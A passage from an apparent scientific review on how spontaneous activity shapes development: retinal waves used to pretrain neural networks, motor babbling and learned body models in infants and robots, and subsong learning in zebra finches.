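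This is the best evidence that waves can do more than fill the time before real data arrives. For a short period, training on waves improved the network more than training on the film used to test it. May and colleagues conclude that waves prime a visual system in a way that direct exposure to natural scenes cannot. But the networks ended up performing equally well, so the result supports the narrower claim that waves helped them reach that performance sooner. TUM's *How artificial intelligence can learn from mice* (2025), the university's announcement of the work, describes the wave-trained networks as faster and more accurate without mentioning that the difference faded.

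The result also depends little on how realistic the waves are. Squares that moved across the frame helped about as much as directional waves. Blurring the waves made them slightly more useful, perhaps because natural scenes contain soft edges and shades of grey. The temporal-to-nasal bias made little difference, even though the corridor film was full of similar motion. The benefit seems to come from a clear edge that moves smoothly. Natural selection may have favoured waves over other moving patterns simply because a small circuit can produce them.

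The benefit also appeared in two other types of recurrent network, and with outdoor footage from a camera on a cat's head, in which the view jerks about and objects appear without warning. Wave training changed the networks in some of the same ways as natural films. For example, the input that most strongly activated one chosen output unit covered a smaller area in the earliest of the ten frames and was about 40% stronger in the last frame, which is the most useful for predicting what comes next. After training on the corridor, it was 37% stronger in the last frame.

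A mouse pup's eyes are shut, so it could not be viewing natural scenes instead of waves. Its situation is therefore closer to the first comparison, in which extra training on waves gave the network a head start, than to the equal-time test, in which waves replaced natural scenes. The benefit may last only a few days, but the pup is beginning to move around then and could well need to see.

### What networks learn from waves

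In *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023) used about 60,000 frames of real waves from four mouse retinas, and a larger set of simulated ones. Their network turns each frame into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for consecutive frames of one wave and dissimilar for frames from different waves. The researchers then fixed the network's connections and trained only a final layer to label photographs.

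Wave training helped the network most with recognising a photograph that had been shifted by up to 16 pixels. It helped only slightly with naming the kind of object in a picture or recognising a picture whose colours had changed. This makes sense because a wave is a pattern that changes position, but it doesn't show that two different dogs are the same kind of object. Real and simulated waves worked about equally well.

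Ligeralde and colleagues also measured how easily the network's responses to different objects could be told apart. The responses to 20 versions of one object form a cloud of points. If P clouds are just separable using N of the network's features, the capacity is P/N, which cannot fall below 2/20 = 0.1 with 20 points in each cloud. Wave training raised the capacity for shifted pictures. For ordinary object categories, capacity stayed near the 0.1 minimum whatever the pretraining, so wave training barely helped the network distinguish them.

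Both the arrangement of the pixels and the order of the frames contributed. When the researchers scrambled the pixels but kept the frames in order, pretraining still helped moderately with shifted pictures. The network did worse than one with no pretraining when they scrambled the order of the frames, so training on the wrong regularities can evidently be harmful.

These networks learn by backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each connection contributed to the final error, and few neuroscientists think the brain learns in quite the same way. *Geometry Reveals an Instructive Role of Retinal Waves* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, used a Hebbian rule for pretraining instead. This pretraining still produced better classification than shuffled connections did, especially on noisy data, so the benefit does not require backpropagation during the wave stage.

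In *ReWaRD*, Cappell, Stoll and colleagues (2024) pretrained convolutional networks on still images of simulated waves, and the networks developed edge detectors like those of the primary visual cortex. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from a small patch of the image, and the same connections repeat across all patches. However, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) point out in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* that such networks respond to edges even before training, because their design builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related.

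Pandey and colleagues therefore used transformers, which do not have this assumption built in. They trained small ones, with four to six layers, on up to 160,000 frames of simulated chick waves, rewarding them for responding similarly to frames from the same 300 milliseconds. The early layers became sensitive to the orientation of lines. Later layers grouped unfamiliar objects by shape instead of colour, and responded to progressively larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have a similar organisation. The networks developed none of these features when the researchers scrambled the order of the frames.

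A network may favour shape simply because it was not trained on colour, since a wave contains nothing that corresponds to the colour of an object. The study did not train transformers on other smooth films, such as moving squares or natural video. It shows that smoothly changing input can produce this organisation, and waves are one source of such input.

### How much information the waves contain

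An individual wave contains a fair amount of detail. Take a retina simplified to a grid of 64 by 64 cells, the size that May and colleagues simulated. Specifying where a wave starts takes log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. Suppose that 30 steps trace its outline and that each step can go in any of eight directions, which adds 30 × 3 = 90 bits. A wave then takes about 100 bits to describe. At one wave a minute, from three days before birth until two weeks after it, each eye produces about 25,000 waves. The two eyes together produce

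2 × 25,000 × 100 = 5 × 10⁶ bits.

Waves cannot specify the brain's wiring connection by connection, because a list of the connections in the small piece of mouse cortex described earlier would take 9 billion bits, 1,800 times the total for the waves. The outline is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if that total were wrong by a factor of ten.

Most of those 5 million bits are also random. Neither the genome nor the outside world determines where on the retina a particular wave will start. Littermates get different series of waves but end up with much the same visual system.

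The useful information is in what the waves have in common. Butts and Rokhsar (2001), in *The information content of spontaneous retinal waves*, measured how much the timing of activity reveals about the positions of cells. They took pairs of ganglion cells at a distance r from each other and noted the difference Δt between the times at which the two began to fire. The mutual information between r and Δt is

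I = Σ p(r, Δt) log₂ [p(r, Δt) / (p(r) p(Δt))],

where p is the probability of each value or pair of values. If timing differences were the same at every distance, I would be zero. Butts (2002), in *Retinal Waves*, gives the result for newborn ferrets as 0.125 bits for each comparison.

An axon needs 12 bits to find its place among 4,096 positions. At 0.125 bits per comparison, that takes at least 96 comparisons. Ferrets have a wave about every two minutes, so one comparison per wave would take a little over three hours. In practice it must take longer, because timing reveals distance but not direction, and successive comparisons partly repeat the same information. On the other hand, a single wave allows comparisons with many neighbours, and chemical signals have already brought the axon to roughly the right region. Since waves continue for weeks, they seem to provide more than enough information.

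Specifying the positions of all 4,096 axons takes about 49,000 bits. The genome does not have to encode this information because the layout of the retina supplies it.

A Hebbian rule can extract this information even if its timing is crude. A burst contains 11 spikes on average, but Butts reports that the timing of individual spikes adds no information beyond the timing of the burst, and neither does measuring burst times more precisely than a tenth of a second. A rule that only separates bursts less than a second apart from all others captures nearly all the information. The waves must stay local for this to work, which fits the blurred maps of mice without the beta-2 receptor.

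### Why a short generator can be useful

The genome's own contribution is smaller still. Godfrey and Swindale (2007), in *Retinal Wave Behavior through Activity-Dependent Refractory Periods*, produced realistic waves from spontaneous bursts, local connections and one further assumption, that a cell which receives more input while active is less responsive afterwards and waits longer before its next spontaneous burst. The waves start at random places and their borders never repeat. The simulator that Pandey and colleagues used, which is based on this model, has settings for such things as the frequency of waves and the length of the recovery period, with different values for chicks, ferrets, mice, rabbits and turtles. If there were ten settings and each had to be right to one part in a hundred, they would take

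10 × log₂ 100 ≈ 66 bits.

The genome also has to specify the cells and their connections, which takes far more information, but the animal needs most of those cells for adult vision anyway.

The retina produces millions of random bits from this small specification. They add no knowledge about the world, but a network can still learn a great deal about how to organise itself from a short rule. A grid of 4,096 cells contains about 8.4 million pairs, and an untrained network without built-in assumptions treats neighbouring cells no differently from distant ones. The rule that nearby cells tend to be active together, and that activity moves smoothly from one to the next, applies to every pair. It also holds for natural scenes, where an object's surface covers neighbouring points and usually shifts a little at a time.

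A network that learns from examples needs examples of such a rule before it can use it, and the randomness of the waves makes those examples more representative. If every wave started in the same place and stopped at the same border, cells on opposite sides of the border would hardly ever fire together, and the network would learn a division that does not exist. Random starting points and changing borders average this out, so the network learns only what is true everywhere on the retina.

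Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, suggest that the visual system learns from waves and from real scenes in the same way, a strategy they call innate learning. Behpour, Field and Albert (2021), in *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*, note the advantage that the same learning algorithm can then work both before and after the eyes open. Beyond that algorithm, the genome has to specify only a mechanism that generates the waves.

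Pandey and colleagues go further, arguing that genes need not have a central role in producing the newborn-like organisation, since it emerged in their transformers from training alone. But their training data came from a simulator whose settings match recordings from real chicks, and in a chick, genes build the circuit that makes the waves. Genes can therefore guide the organisation of the visual system through the data it learns from, without specifying that organisation directly.

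The estimate also helps explain why the early advantage fades. Real scenes contain the same general regularities as waves, along with much that waves lack, so a network that trains on enough real film eventually learns both. Waves present the regularities without textures, shadows or unfamiliar objects, which may be why a network learns them faster from waves.

### Whether the order of the waves matters

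If evolution has ordered the waves to suit the developing circuit, a network should learn more from them in their natural order than in another. May and colleagues used waves typical of different ages but trained each network on only one type. Both types helped about equally, which gives little sign that a particular kind of wave suits a particular stage of learning but does not rule out a benefit from the sequence.

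The order of training can matter with real pictures. May and colleagues cite work in which networks recognised faces over a wider range of image resolutions if they had trained on blurred pictures before sharp ones. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) applied a similar idea to sharpness, colour and contrast, changing all three over the course of training to follow measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25. The resulting networks were robust and relied on shape.

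These experiments make a staged curriculum of waves more plausible, but they used gradually improving pictures of the real world, and retinal waves don't depict the world at all. A closer test would train networks on all three stages of waves in the natural order, in reverse order, and mixed together, with the same total amount of each stage. If the order made no difference, the waves might change only because the retina is maturing.

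## Motor babbling: learning a body by moving it

An animal can learn regularities that hold for almost any eye from retinal waves, but it also has to learn about its own body. Limbs vary in length and weight and change as they grow, so inherited wiring can only roughly specify which command will bring a hand to a given place. Motor babbling is repeated, variable movement that an animal makes before it has the skill the movement will later support. Each movement gives the animal data about what a command does to its own body at its current age.

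### The earliest movements

Human embryos begin to move at around six to nine weeks of gestation, as soon as motor neurons form, according to *Quantity of spontaneous touches to body and surface*. Fetuses then start to make startles, which are sudden jerks, and general movements, in which the arms, legs and trunk all move in a varied sequence. *Pregnant Agencies* treats these two kinds of movement as the start of sensorimotor life. *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior* (Fagard, Esseily and colleagues, 2018) calls this activity a primitive motor babbling, from which the fetus starts to build a map of its body.

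The most frequent early movements happen in active sleep, the infant form of REM sleep, when the muscles are slack except for brief twitches of the fingers, limbs and face. Sokoloff, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Twitching in sleeping premature infants provides a sensitive behavioral assay*, counted twitches in 29 premature infants, 34 to 35 weeks after the mother's last period, and in 12 full-term infants about six weeks old. Full-term infants twitch about 600 times an hour and spend about eight hours a day in active sleep, or about 4,800 twitches a day. Premature infants twitch at a similar rate but spend about twice as long in active sleep, so their daily total approaches 10,000. As infants get older, a larger share of their twitches occurs in the fingers and toes. The most premature infants had spent over four weeks longer outside the womb than the others, yet they twitched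 in much the same way, so the pattern seems to depend more on how mature the nervous system is than on experience since birth, though the groups were small.

Awake newborns also move a great deal. Whitehead, Meek and colleagues (2020) found in *Long-range temporal organisation of limb movement kinematics in human neonates* that healthy newborns' movements rise and fall in a cycle of about an hour. *Prospective organization of neonatal arm movements* argues that most newborn arm movements are not reflexes, because they occur without a stimulus. These movements are still far from skilled. Rolf and Steil point out in *Goal Babbling* that infants cannot reach for an object at birth, and that people have more than 600 skeletal muscles to coordinate.

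### A command and its consequence

When an infant's nervous system sends a command u to an arm, the arm moves, and receptors in its muscles and skin send back a sensation s. Together they form a training pair, (u, s). A learner can use u to make a prediction ŝ of the sensation, then adjust its connections to reduce the error (s − ŝ)². This is supervised learning, with s as the correct answer. It needs no reward, because a useless movement is as informative about the arm as a useful one. Vocal babbling produces the same kind of pair, except that s also includes sound.

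To pair a command with the resulting sensation, the learner needs a record of the command. *Corollary discharge in precerebellar nuclei of sleeping infant rats* describes how motor areas provide this record by sending copies of their commands to parts of the brain that do not produce movement. These copies also help an animal distinguish sensations it caused from those caused by something else.

This data can train two kinds of model. *Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics* (Rolf, Steil and Gienger, 2010) defines a forward model as one that predicts the consequence of a command, and an inverse model as one that gives a command that would produce a desired consequence. In people, forward prediction happens largely in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey, compares it to the "world models" that current robots use to predict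 the results of their actions.

### An arm with two joints

Take an arm with two segments, each half a metre long, that moves in a vertical plane. Let θ₁ be the angle of the upper arm above the horizontal, and θ₂ the angle by which the elbow bends away from straight. The hand's distance out from the shoulder, x, and its height above the shoulder, y, are

x = 0.5 cos θ₁ + 0.5 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = 0.5 sin θ₁ + 0.5 sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

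The learner does not know these formulas. It sets the two angles at random and notes where the hand ends up. Angles of 30° and 60°, for example, put the hand 0.43 metres out and 0.75 metres up. After enough trials, it has learned a forward model, which means it can predict where the hand will end up even for angles it has never tried. It can do this because a small change in the angles moves the hand only slightly.

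It might seem that the learner could get an inverse model by training on the same pairs backwards, with the hand's position as input and the angles as output. The trouble is that different postures can put the hand in the same place. Suppose the target is 0.5 metres out and 0.5 metres up. The arm can reach it with angles of 0° and 90°, or with angles of 90° and −90°, which bend the elbow the other way. If both postures are in the data, a learner that minimises squared error has to choose one output g for each joint that makes

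(g − a)² + (g − b)²

as small as possible, where a and b are that joint's angles in the two postures. The answer is their average, (a + b)/2. For the shoulder that is 45°, and for the elbow 0°. The arm is now straight, with the hand 0.71 metres out and 0.71 metres up, and it misses the target by 29 centimetres.

A human elbow bends only one way, but the whole arm can move in about seven independent ways, counting the shoulder, elbow, forearm and wrist. A position in space has only three coordinates, so people can reach most points in countless postures, and averaging these postures can fail in the same way. A forward model avoids the problem because each posture puts the hand in exactly one place.

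### Random movements and chosen goals

Random sampling also becomes impractical as the number of joints grows. If each joint has ten settings, n joints have 10ⁿ combinations, so seven joints have 10 million. An infant who twitched one arm into a new posture 10,000 times a day would need 1,000 days to try them all. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation for 50 joints, which have 10⁵⁰ combinations, far more than the number of milliseconds since the universe began (about 5 × 10²⁰). A learner that generalises does not have to try every combination, but the amount of data it needs can still grow very quickly.

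A learner can reduce the load by moving one joint at a time. Seven joints then require only 70 settings. *Embodied Self-Supervised Learning (EMSSL) with Sampling and Training Coordination* (2023) notes that the learner may then miss whatever depends on several joints moving together. Twitches, which are brief and often confined to one part of a limb, look a little like this one-joint strategy.

Goal babbling reduces the load differently, by sampling outcomes instead of movements. The learner picks a place for the hand, tries to get there using its current inverse model, and learns from where the hand actually goes. A grid with ten positions along each of three dimensions has 1,000 targets, whether the arm has seven joints or fifty. The learner also needs to know only one posture that reaches each target.

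In Rolf and colleagues' version, the simulated arm starts near a resting posture and tries to move its hand along a line of targets. Small random disturbances make each attempt slightly different, so the arm sometimes reaches places it could not reach before. The learner gives an example a high weight if the hand moved in the intended direction and moved far for the amount the joints turned. Examples in which the hand went backwards, or the joints turned without moving the hand, get little or no weight. This filters out most of the conflicting postures that would spoil an average. The number of disturbed attempts in each round should exceed the number of joints, so the work grows with the number of joints, but far more slowly than 10ⁿ.

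Rolf and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated two-joint arm, one metre long, that had to bring its hand to a given height. Random babbling produced a wrong inverse model because the learner averaged incompatible postures. Goal babbling produced an accurate one. The team then tested only goal babbling on arms with up to 50 joints, and the 50-joint arm came within about two centimetres of the target height. On a simulated humanoid robot, the hand's position was off by around 1.5 centimetres.

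They concluded that random exploration is neither sufficient for such bodies nor necessary. The claim that it is insufficient is too broad, because they tested only one small arm and a learner that averages. A learner that kept alternative postures separate might do better with random data. Still, *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013) also found that exploring goals worked better than exploring motor commands, on simulated arms of several shapes with many more joints than the task required. On a real eight-joint arm, the same method found the limits of the arm's reach and then concentrated on goals inside them.

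Random movement may also help a learner find different ways to reach the same goal. In *Local Online Motor Babbling*, Liu, Hitzmann and colleagues (2019) point out that goal babbling learns as few solutions as possible, although the others can be valuable. For instance, a muscle-driven arm can hold its hand in one place with its muscles stiff or relaxed. Their ten-joint robot arm first learned by goal babbling, then varied its commands around each goal to find the alternatives.

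More recent robots combine the methods. In *Towards Bio-Inspired Robotic Trajectory Planning via Self-Supervised RNN* (2025), a robot learned forward and inverse models from random movements, and a second network used these models to draft and correct a path for the hand. The robot didn't need an engineer to describe its body, but the system is preliminary and ignores obstacles. In *Baby Sophia* (Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2025), a simulated infant learned what its hands look like through motor babbling. It then learned to look at its hands and touch its own body, using rewards designed to imitate curiosity.

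Those rewards supplied preferences, which babbling had not. A forward model contains none, and an inverse model can get a hand to a toy without giving the infant any reason to want it. Rolf and colleagues chose their targets at random, but the evidence they review suggests that babies attempt goal-directed arm movements within days of birth. Goal babbling could therefore begin almost at once while infants are awake, and twitches would supply data without goals during sleep.

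### Feedback from twitches and waking movements

Mark Blumberg's group at the University of Iowa has studied how twitches affect the brains of infant rats. *Sleep as a driver of pre- and postnatal brain development* equates the brain development of a ten-day-old rat with that of a full-term human newborn. In rats, the brainstem, especially a structure called the red nucleus, sends the commands for twitches, and the cortex contributes little or nothing.

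Tiriac and Blumberg (2016), in *Gating of reafference in the external cuneate nucleus during self-generated movements*, recorded brain activity in rats eight to ten days old as they cycled between sleep and waking. A twitch of the forelimb set off a burst of activity in the sensorimotor cortex about a tenth of a second later. Waking movements are much larger but set off hardly any activity there.

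The difference arises in the external cuneate nucleus, a brainstem relay for signals from the forelimb muscles. When the researchers used drugs to block inhibition there, feedback from waking movements got through. Feedback from twitches did not change, so inhibition had not been holding it back. When an experimenter stimulated the limb, the relay responded about equally whether pups were asleep or awake. The inhibition therefore applies only to feedback from a pup's own waking movements.

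In adults, cancelling expected feedback makes unexpected sensations stand out. But a young cortex has yet to learn what to expect, and cancelling the feedback removes the sensation it needs to pair with each movement. Feedback from twitches is not cancelled, and twitches occur one at a time while the muscles are otherwise slack, which should make it easier to match a sensation to the movement that caused it. *Developmental 'awakening' of primary motor cortex to the sensory consequences of movement* reports that the motor cortex starts responding to waking movements at eleven to twelve days, and proposes that the inhibition in the relay has stopped by then.

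Richardson, Sokoloff and Blumberg (2025), in *A transient feature of the inferior olive*, studied the copy of the motor command. The inferior olive is a brainstem nucleus that connects to the cerebellum through axons called climbing fibres. In twelve-day-old rats, its cells fired within 50 milliseconds of the start of a twitch, which suggests that they were responding to the command and not to feedback. At that age, they responded only weakly when the experimenters made the limb move, but by twenty days they responded strongly.

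To predict movement, the cerebellum has to learn how long after a command the feedback will arrive. The delay is longer for a hindlimb than for a forelimb, and it changes as a pup triples in size over its first three weeks. By twenty days of age, the cerebellum can make this prediction, and activity in part of the thalamus tracks a twitch as it happens, without the lag it would have if it relied on feedback alone.

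To find out whether the copies are necessary, the team destroyed the climbing fibres in some rats at twelve days and in others at nineteen, then recorded from the thalamus of both groups at twenty days. Thalamic activity still matched the movement in the rats treated at nineteen days, but peaked too late in those treated at twelve. The fibres were evidently necessary while the forward model was forming, but once formed, it could run without them for at least a day.

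This is the most direct evidence so far that the brain builds a forward model from the signals that accompany self-generated movement, but it has two weaknesses. First, the rats treated early had gone eight days without climbing fibres and the others only one, and Richardson and colleagues expect that even a finished model would slowly decay without them. Second, the treatment left the twitches in place and also removed the copies of any waking commands that travel by the same route. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs climbing fibres, which carry twitch commands at this age, but not that the model is learned from twitches in particular.

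The evidence in humans is more limited. *Maturation of Sensori-Motor Functional Responses in the Preterm Brain* found that when premature infants moved a wrist, a matching area of sensorimotor cortex became active. The brain scans were too slow to separate the command to move from the sensory feedback from the movement, so the activity could reflect either.

### Muscle activity in the first three months

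Kanazawa, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Open-ended movements structure sensorimotor information in early human development*, looked for signs of learning in waking movements. They recorded 12 newborns less than ten days old and 10 three-month-olds for 60 seconds each, using infrared cameras and 51 markers on the body. Since they could not record from every muscle, they fed the movements into a computer model of an infant's skeleton and muscles. The model estimated the activity of 144 muscles and the stretch signal that each would send back, 288 signals in all. The researchers then tested whether the recent past of one signal in each pair helped to predict the other.

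The signals fell into 22 groups, most centred on particular joints, and the overall pattern was similar at both ages. In the older infants, however, muscle activity in one limb better predicted later signals in another, while stretch signals predicted them less well. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that the first change may reflect an emerging internal model and the second the fading of early reflexes.

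They also identified 12 states, each a recurring pattern of influence among the groups. The three-month-olds moved from one state to another sooner than the newborns did, a behaviour the team calls sensorimotor wandering. The order of states was distinguishable from random in the older infants but not in the newborns. Sequences of three states also recurred across babies at a rate of 0.02 to 0.09 in newborns and 0.20 to 0.27 in three-month-olds. This direct comparison is more convincing than the difference in statistical significance, since one result can reach significance and another fall short without the two groups differing much.

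This study did not test whether spontaneous movements aid development, although the University of Tokyo's announcement of it, *Spontaneous baby movements have purpose* (2022), presents it as evidence that they do. It compared different babies at two ages, three months apart, for a minute each, and their nervous systems would have matured over that time whether or not they learned anything from moving. The muscle signals were also estimates. *Generating variability from motor primitives during infant locomotor development* used recordings from the leg muscles of 18 infants followed from birth until they walked. Newborns had the fewest basic patterns of muscle activity, but their movements varied the most from one to the next.

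### Whether early movement is only noise

All this movement might just be what an immature nervous system does when it cannot yet keep its muscles still. The movements have structure, which could suggest that they are more than noise. In *Infants' spontaneous movements explore arm dynamics*, García Guzmán and Ros compared the arm movements of 20 infants with two artificial sets, one resembling reaches and one designed to reveal as much as possible about the arm's mechanics. The infants' movements were more exploratory than the first set but less so than the second. But this structure is poor evidence that the movements have a function, because an arm has weight and springy muscles, so even random commands will make it swing in characteristic ways.

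A motor babbler needs some noise, or random variation, in its movements. In *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025), a simulated infant had to discover which of its limbs was attached to a hanging mobile. It learned quickly only with a moderate amount of noise.

The kind of noise also matters. López and colleagues filmed four infants between 8 and 30 weeks old and found that the power of their movements fell with frequency f, roughly as 1/f^β. β is 0 for jitter that is unrelated from one moment to the next, and larger for smoother motion. In the infants, it rose with age from about 0.7 to 0.9. The team then added noise with the same gradual increase in β to the actions of simulated agents learning from reward, on 12 tasks with two learning algorithms. Jitter tends to cancel itself out and keep an agent near its starting point, while very smooth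 noise carries it to the edge of the available space and keeps it there. The infant-like noise had the best average score and beat jitter in 56% of paired runs. Noise with a constant β of 0.75 did almost as well on average, so there is little evidence that the gradual change itself helped. Infant movement could therefore be good training data as well as a by-product of immaturity.

A yoked control could test whether twitching serves learning. A device would move one pup's limb whenever another pup twitched, so that both received similar feedback but only the second had issued the commands. If learning depends on pairing commands with feedback, the first pup should form a poorer forward model. Preventing twitches altogether would be simpler but less informative, because it would probably also disturb sleep and weaken the muscles.

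As with retinal waves, the most informative test would change the timing of the signals but not their amount. Suppose an experimenter could delay the feedback from every twitch of one forelimb by an extra 50 milliseconds throughout the second and third weeks. If twitches only permit the cerebellum to mature, its predictions for that limb should be normal or generally poor. If the cerebellum learns from the twitches, its predictions should be precise but 50 milliseconds late.

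## Subsong: what a young songbird practises and what it aims at

Motor babbling can teach an infant how to move its hand to any point within reach, but gives it no reason to prefer one point to another. Young songbirds also babble, but their babbling develops into one particular kind of song. Much of the evidence comes from the zebra finch, a species in which only males sing and each male normally keeps a single song for life.

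### From listening to a fixed song

A young male first memorises the song of an adult, called his tutor. *Social and auditory experience shapes forebrain responsiveness in zebra finches* reviews evidence that males do not reproduce songs they heard before about three or four weeks of age, although sounds can affect nestlings and even embryos in other ways.

At about 30 days old, a young male starts to produce subsong, the bird's version of babbling. It consists of quiet bursts of sound, called syllables, whose length and pitch vary widely. According to *Neural Mechanisms of Early Motor Control in the Vocal Behavior of Juvenile Songbirds* (Aronov, 2010), he produces hundreds to thousands of syllables a day, even with no other bird to hear them. Between about 40 and 50 days, subsong gives way to plastic song, in which recognisable syllables begin to recur but still vary a good deal.

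The song becomes fixed at 80 to 100 days as a motif of up to a second, repeated with the same notes in the same order. Scharff and Nottebohm (1991), in *A Comparative Study of the Behavioral Deficits following Lesions of Various Parts*, counted 5 to 11 notes in the motifs of their birds, and the length of a given note typically varied by less than five milliseconds. By this age a male has sung about a million syllables, an average of roughly 17,000 per day of practice.

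### The template and its two parts

To get better at singing, a bird needs a stored standard to compare his attempts with, which biologists call the template. According to *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong*, the biologist Peter Marler thought the template had two functions. It filters what a young bird hears, favouring songs of his own species, and it guides his practice once he starts to sing. These functions correspond to the template's two components, an inborn bias towards species-typical song and a learned memory of a particular tutor's song.

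*Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* demonstrates the learned component of song. It describes an attempt to restore the wild song of regent honeyeaters, a critically endangered Australian species, in a zoo population. At first, only two males, both of wild origin, sang the song typical of the Blue Mountains. In the first year, no juveniles learned it from recordings alone or from a live tutor shared by a large group. After the keepers changed the tutoring, 32 males sang it, 42% of the zoo population's males.

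To find the inborn component, researchers have to raise birds without a tutor. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) compared 52 normally raised males with 17 isolates. Mothers, who do not sing, raised the isolates from day 7, and each isolate lived alone from day 30 until at least day 120. The isolates sang songs with distinct syllables, but the rhythm was irregular, some syllables were very long and monotonous, and the birds stuttered others. A male can evidently start singing, divide his song into syllables and repeat them without a tutor, but he needs one to produce a normal song.

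An isolate can still hear himself, so researchers have also deafened birds before they began to practise. Mori and Wada (2015), in *Audition-Independent Vocal Crystallization Associated with Intrinsic Developmental Gene Expression Dynamics*, deafened birds at 17 to 23 days of age. Their songs eventually became fixed, but much later than normal. Scharff and Nottebohm deafened four males at 26 to 29 days, and as adults these birds had fewer kinds of note than hearing males. Their notes were short and unstable, and 17 of the 22 resembled the noisy sounds of subsong. Birds can therefore sing and settle on a song without hearing, but they need hearing to develop well-formed notes.

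Deafening affects canaries differently. *Recurrent development of song idiosyncrasy without auditory inputs in the canary* reports that canaries that lose their hearing early still develop much of the structure typical of canary song, though with fewer types of syllable. Their motor system may supply structure that a finch has to learn by listening.

A classic argument for an inborn template compares isolates with deaf birds, neither of which can copy a tutor. If an isolate sings better because he can hear himself, he must be correcting his song towards a standard that no other bird taught him. The argument's weakness is that hearing might simply help him control his voice, as it helps people who already know how to speak. Hearing also affects practice from the start. In *Familial bias and auditory feedback regulation of vocal babbling patterns during early song development*, finches that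 lost their hearing within three days of starting subsong kept babbling, but their syllables immediately became shorter.

### A bird that is his own tutor

In *Statistical learning in songbirds* (2017), Fehér, Ljubičić and colleagues let young finches play recordings of their own songs. They isolated 12 pairs of brothers at 30 days. One brother in each pair had a key that, when he pecked it, played one of the last ten songs he had sung. A computer updated the selection every 20 minutes. Most of these birds pecked the key hundreds of times a day. The other brother had no key and heard only his own live singing.

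A finch's own singing, heard live, may be a poor substitute for a tutor. HVC, a brain area that controls adult song, must respond to a tutor's song for the bird to learn it, but it stops responding to sound while the bird sings. Playing the bird's song back to it a little later avoids this problem.

At first the recordings were as shapeless as any subsong, yet the self-tutored birds developed distinct types of syllable as quickly as eight birds trained with a normal adult song. Their isolated brothers took about ten days longer to reach a plateau, and the brothers' syllables never formed such clear groups. The early recordings contained no groups, so the self-tutored birds cannot have copied them. A young finch therefore seems to have an inborn tendency to sort variable sounds into types, and hearing song from outside seems to trigger it.

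The recordings may therefore have had only a permissive role in sorting syllables. They had less effect on the sound of the syllables, which remained slightly closer to isolate song than to normal song. The experiment also doesn't show that the birds needed to hear song in particular, because no group heard recordings of anything else.

### Choosing among the songs of several species

A young bird in the wild hears many species, and the inborn bias helps determine which ones he copies. In the 1970s Marler and Susan Peters played young swamp sparrows artificial songs, some built from swamp sparrow syllables and others from the syllables of the closely related song sparrow. The birds copied only the swamp sparrow syllables, even when the researchers arranged them in a song sparrow's rhythm. The birds heard both kinds equally, so greater exposure to one does not explain the preference.

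This sort of filter may contain only part of a song. Jill Soha and Marler later found that white-crowned sparrows would learn other species' sounds if these followed the whistle that opens white-crowned sparrow songs. The whistle seems to prompt the bird to memorise whatever comes next. Social contact can also outweigh the bias towards a bird's own species' song. For example, zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learn their foster father's song.

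### How isolate song drifted back

The inborn bias might influence how birds copy as well as what they copy. To test this, Fehér and colleagues (2009) housed 13 young males one at a time with an unrelated adult isolate, so the only song they could hear was abnormal. The pupils copied nearly all the tutor's syllables and invented none, but they consistently made certain changes.

Pupils kept syllables shorter than 230 milliseconds at almost exactly the same length but shortened longer ones, in one case from 367 milliseconds to 243. If a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, the pupil reduced its share to 20–30%, which is within the normal range. Random mistakes would have lengthened some syllables and shortened others, but these changes mostly brought the song closer to normal. The pupils were presumably physically able to sing the long syllables, since the isolates had sung them, but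 long syllables may still be harder to sing. The bias could therefore lie in the circuits that produce song as well as in the template.

Some of the pupils then became tutors, and the team continued these chains for up to five generations. A combined measure of the sounds within syllables averaged 1.3 for isolates, 0.3 for their pupils, 0.03 for later generations and −0.4 for normal birds. The later generations no longer differed significantly from normal birds on this measure, but they still differed in the duration of steady sounds and, marginally, in rhythm.

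The researchers described the process with a simple equation. In a reduced form, let d be the average difference between a generation's song and the song on which the chain eventually settles. If pupils reproduce a fraction c of their tutors' difference, then

d(next generation) = c × d(this generation).

If c were 1, copying errors would accumulate and songs would drift indefinitely, but with any c between 0 and 1, the equation predicts that songs will settle near the species norm. Fehér and colleagues estimated c at 0.86 by comparing individual pupils with their tutors. At that rate, halving the difference from the norm would take between four and five generations. This estimate doesn't explain why the average fell from 1.7 above normal to 0.7 above it in a single generation.

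The team also founded a colony with one isolate male and three unrelated females in a large soundproof chamber. Over the first five clutches, the males' songs again moved towards wild song. Young males also copied syllables from their brothers and calls from females, and the rhythm of their songs came closer to normal than in the one-to-one chains. The researchers had one colony with one founding male, and could judge its outcome only qualitatively. The chains are stronger evidence. They included no females, so the drift towards wild song does not require females to favour some songs over others.

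Pupils also adjust normal songs. Tchernichovski, Eisenberg-Edidin and Jarvis (2021), in *Balanced imitation sustains song culture in zebra finches*, studied 160 pairs of tutors and pupils in a large colony and found that pupils improvised more when their tutor's song had little variety. Fostered pupils copied about as accurately as biological sons, so a family's genes did not explain how accurately its pupils copied.

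Together these experiments suggest that the inborn part of the template is fairly loose. It favours certain sounds and limits how long or how common a syllable can be, while the tutor supplies the details. Wild song can therefore be typical of the species even though no finch is born with it.

### Where the variability comes from

Subsong could be what the adult song circuits produce before they mature. In adults, HVC controls the timing of song. It sends signals to a nucleus called RA, which sends commands towards the muscles of the vocal organ and breathing. RA also receives signals from a nucleus called LMAN, the output of a loop through the basal ganglia, deep brain structures involved in learning and controlling movement. Adults can sing without LMAN.

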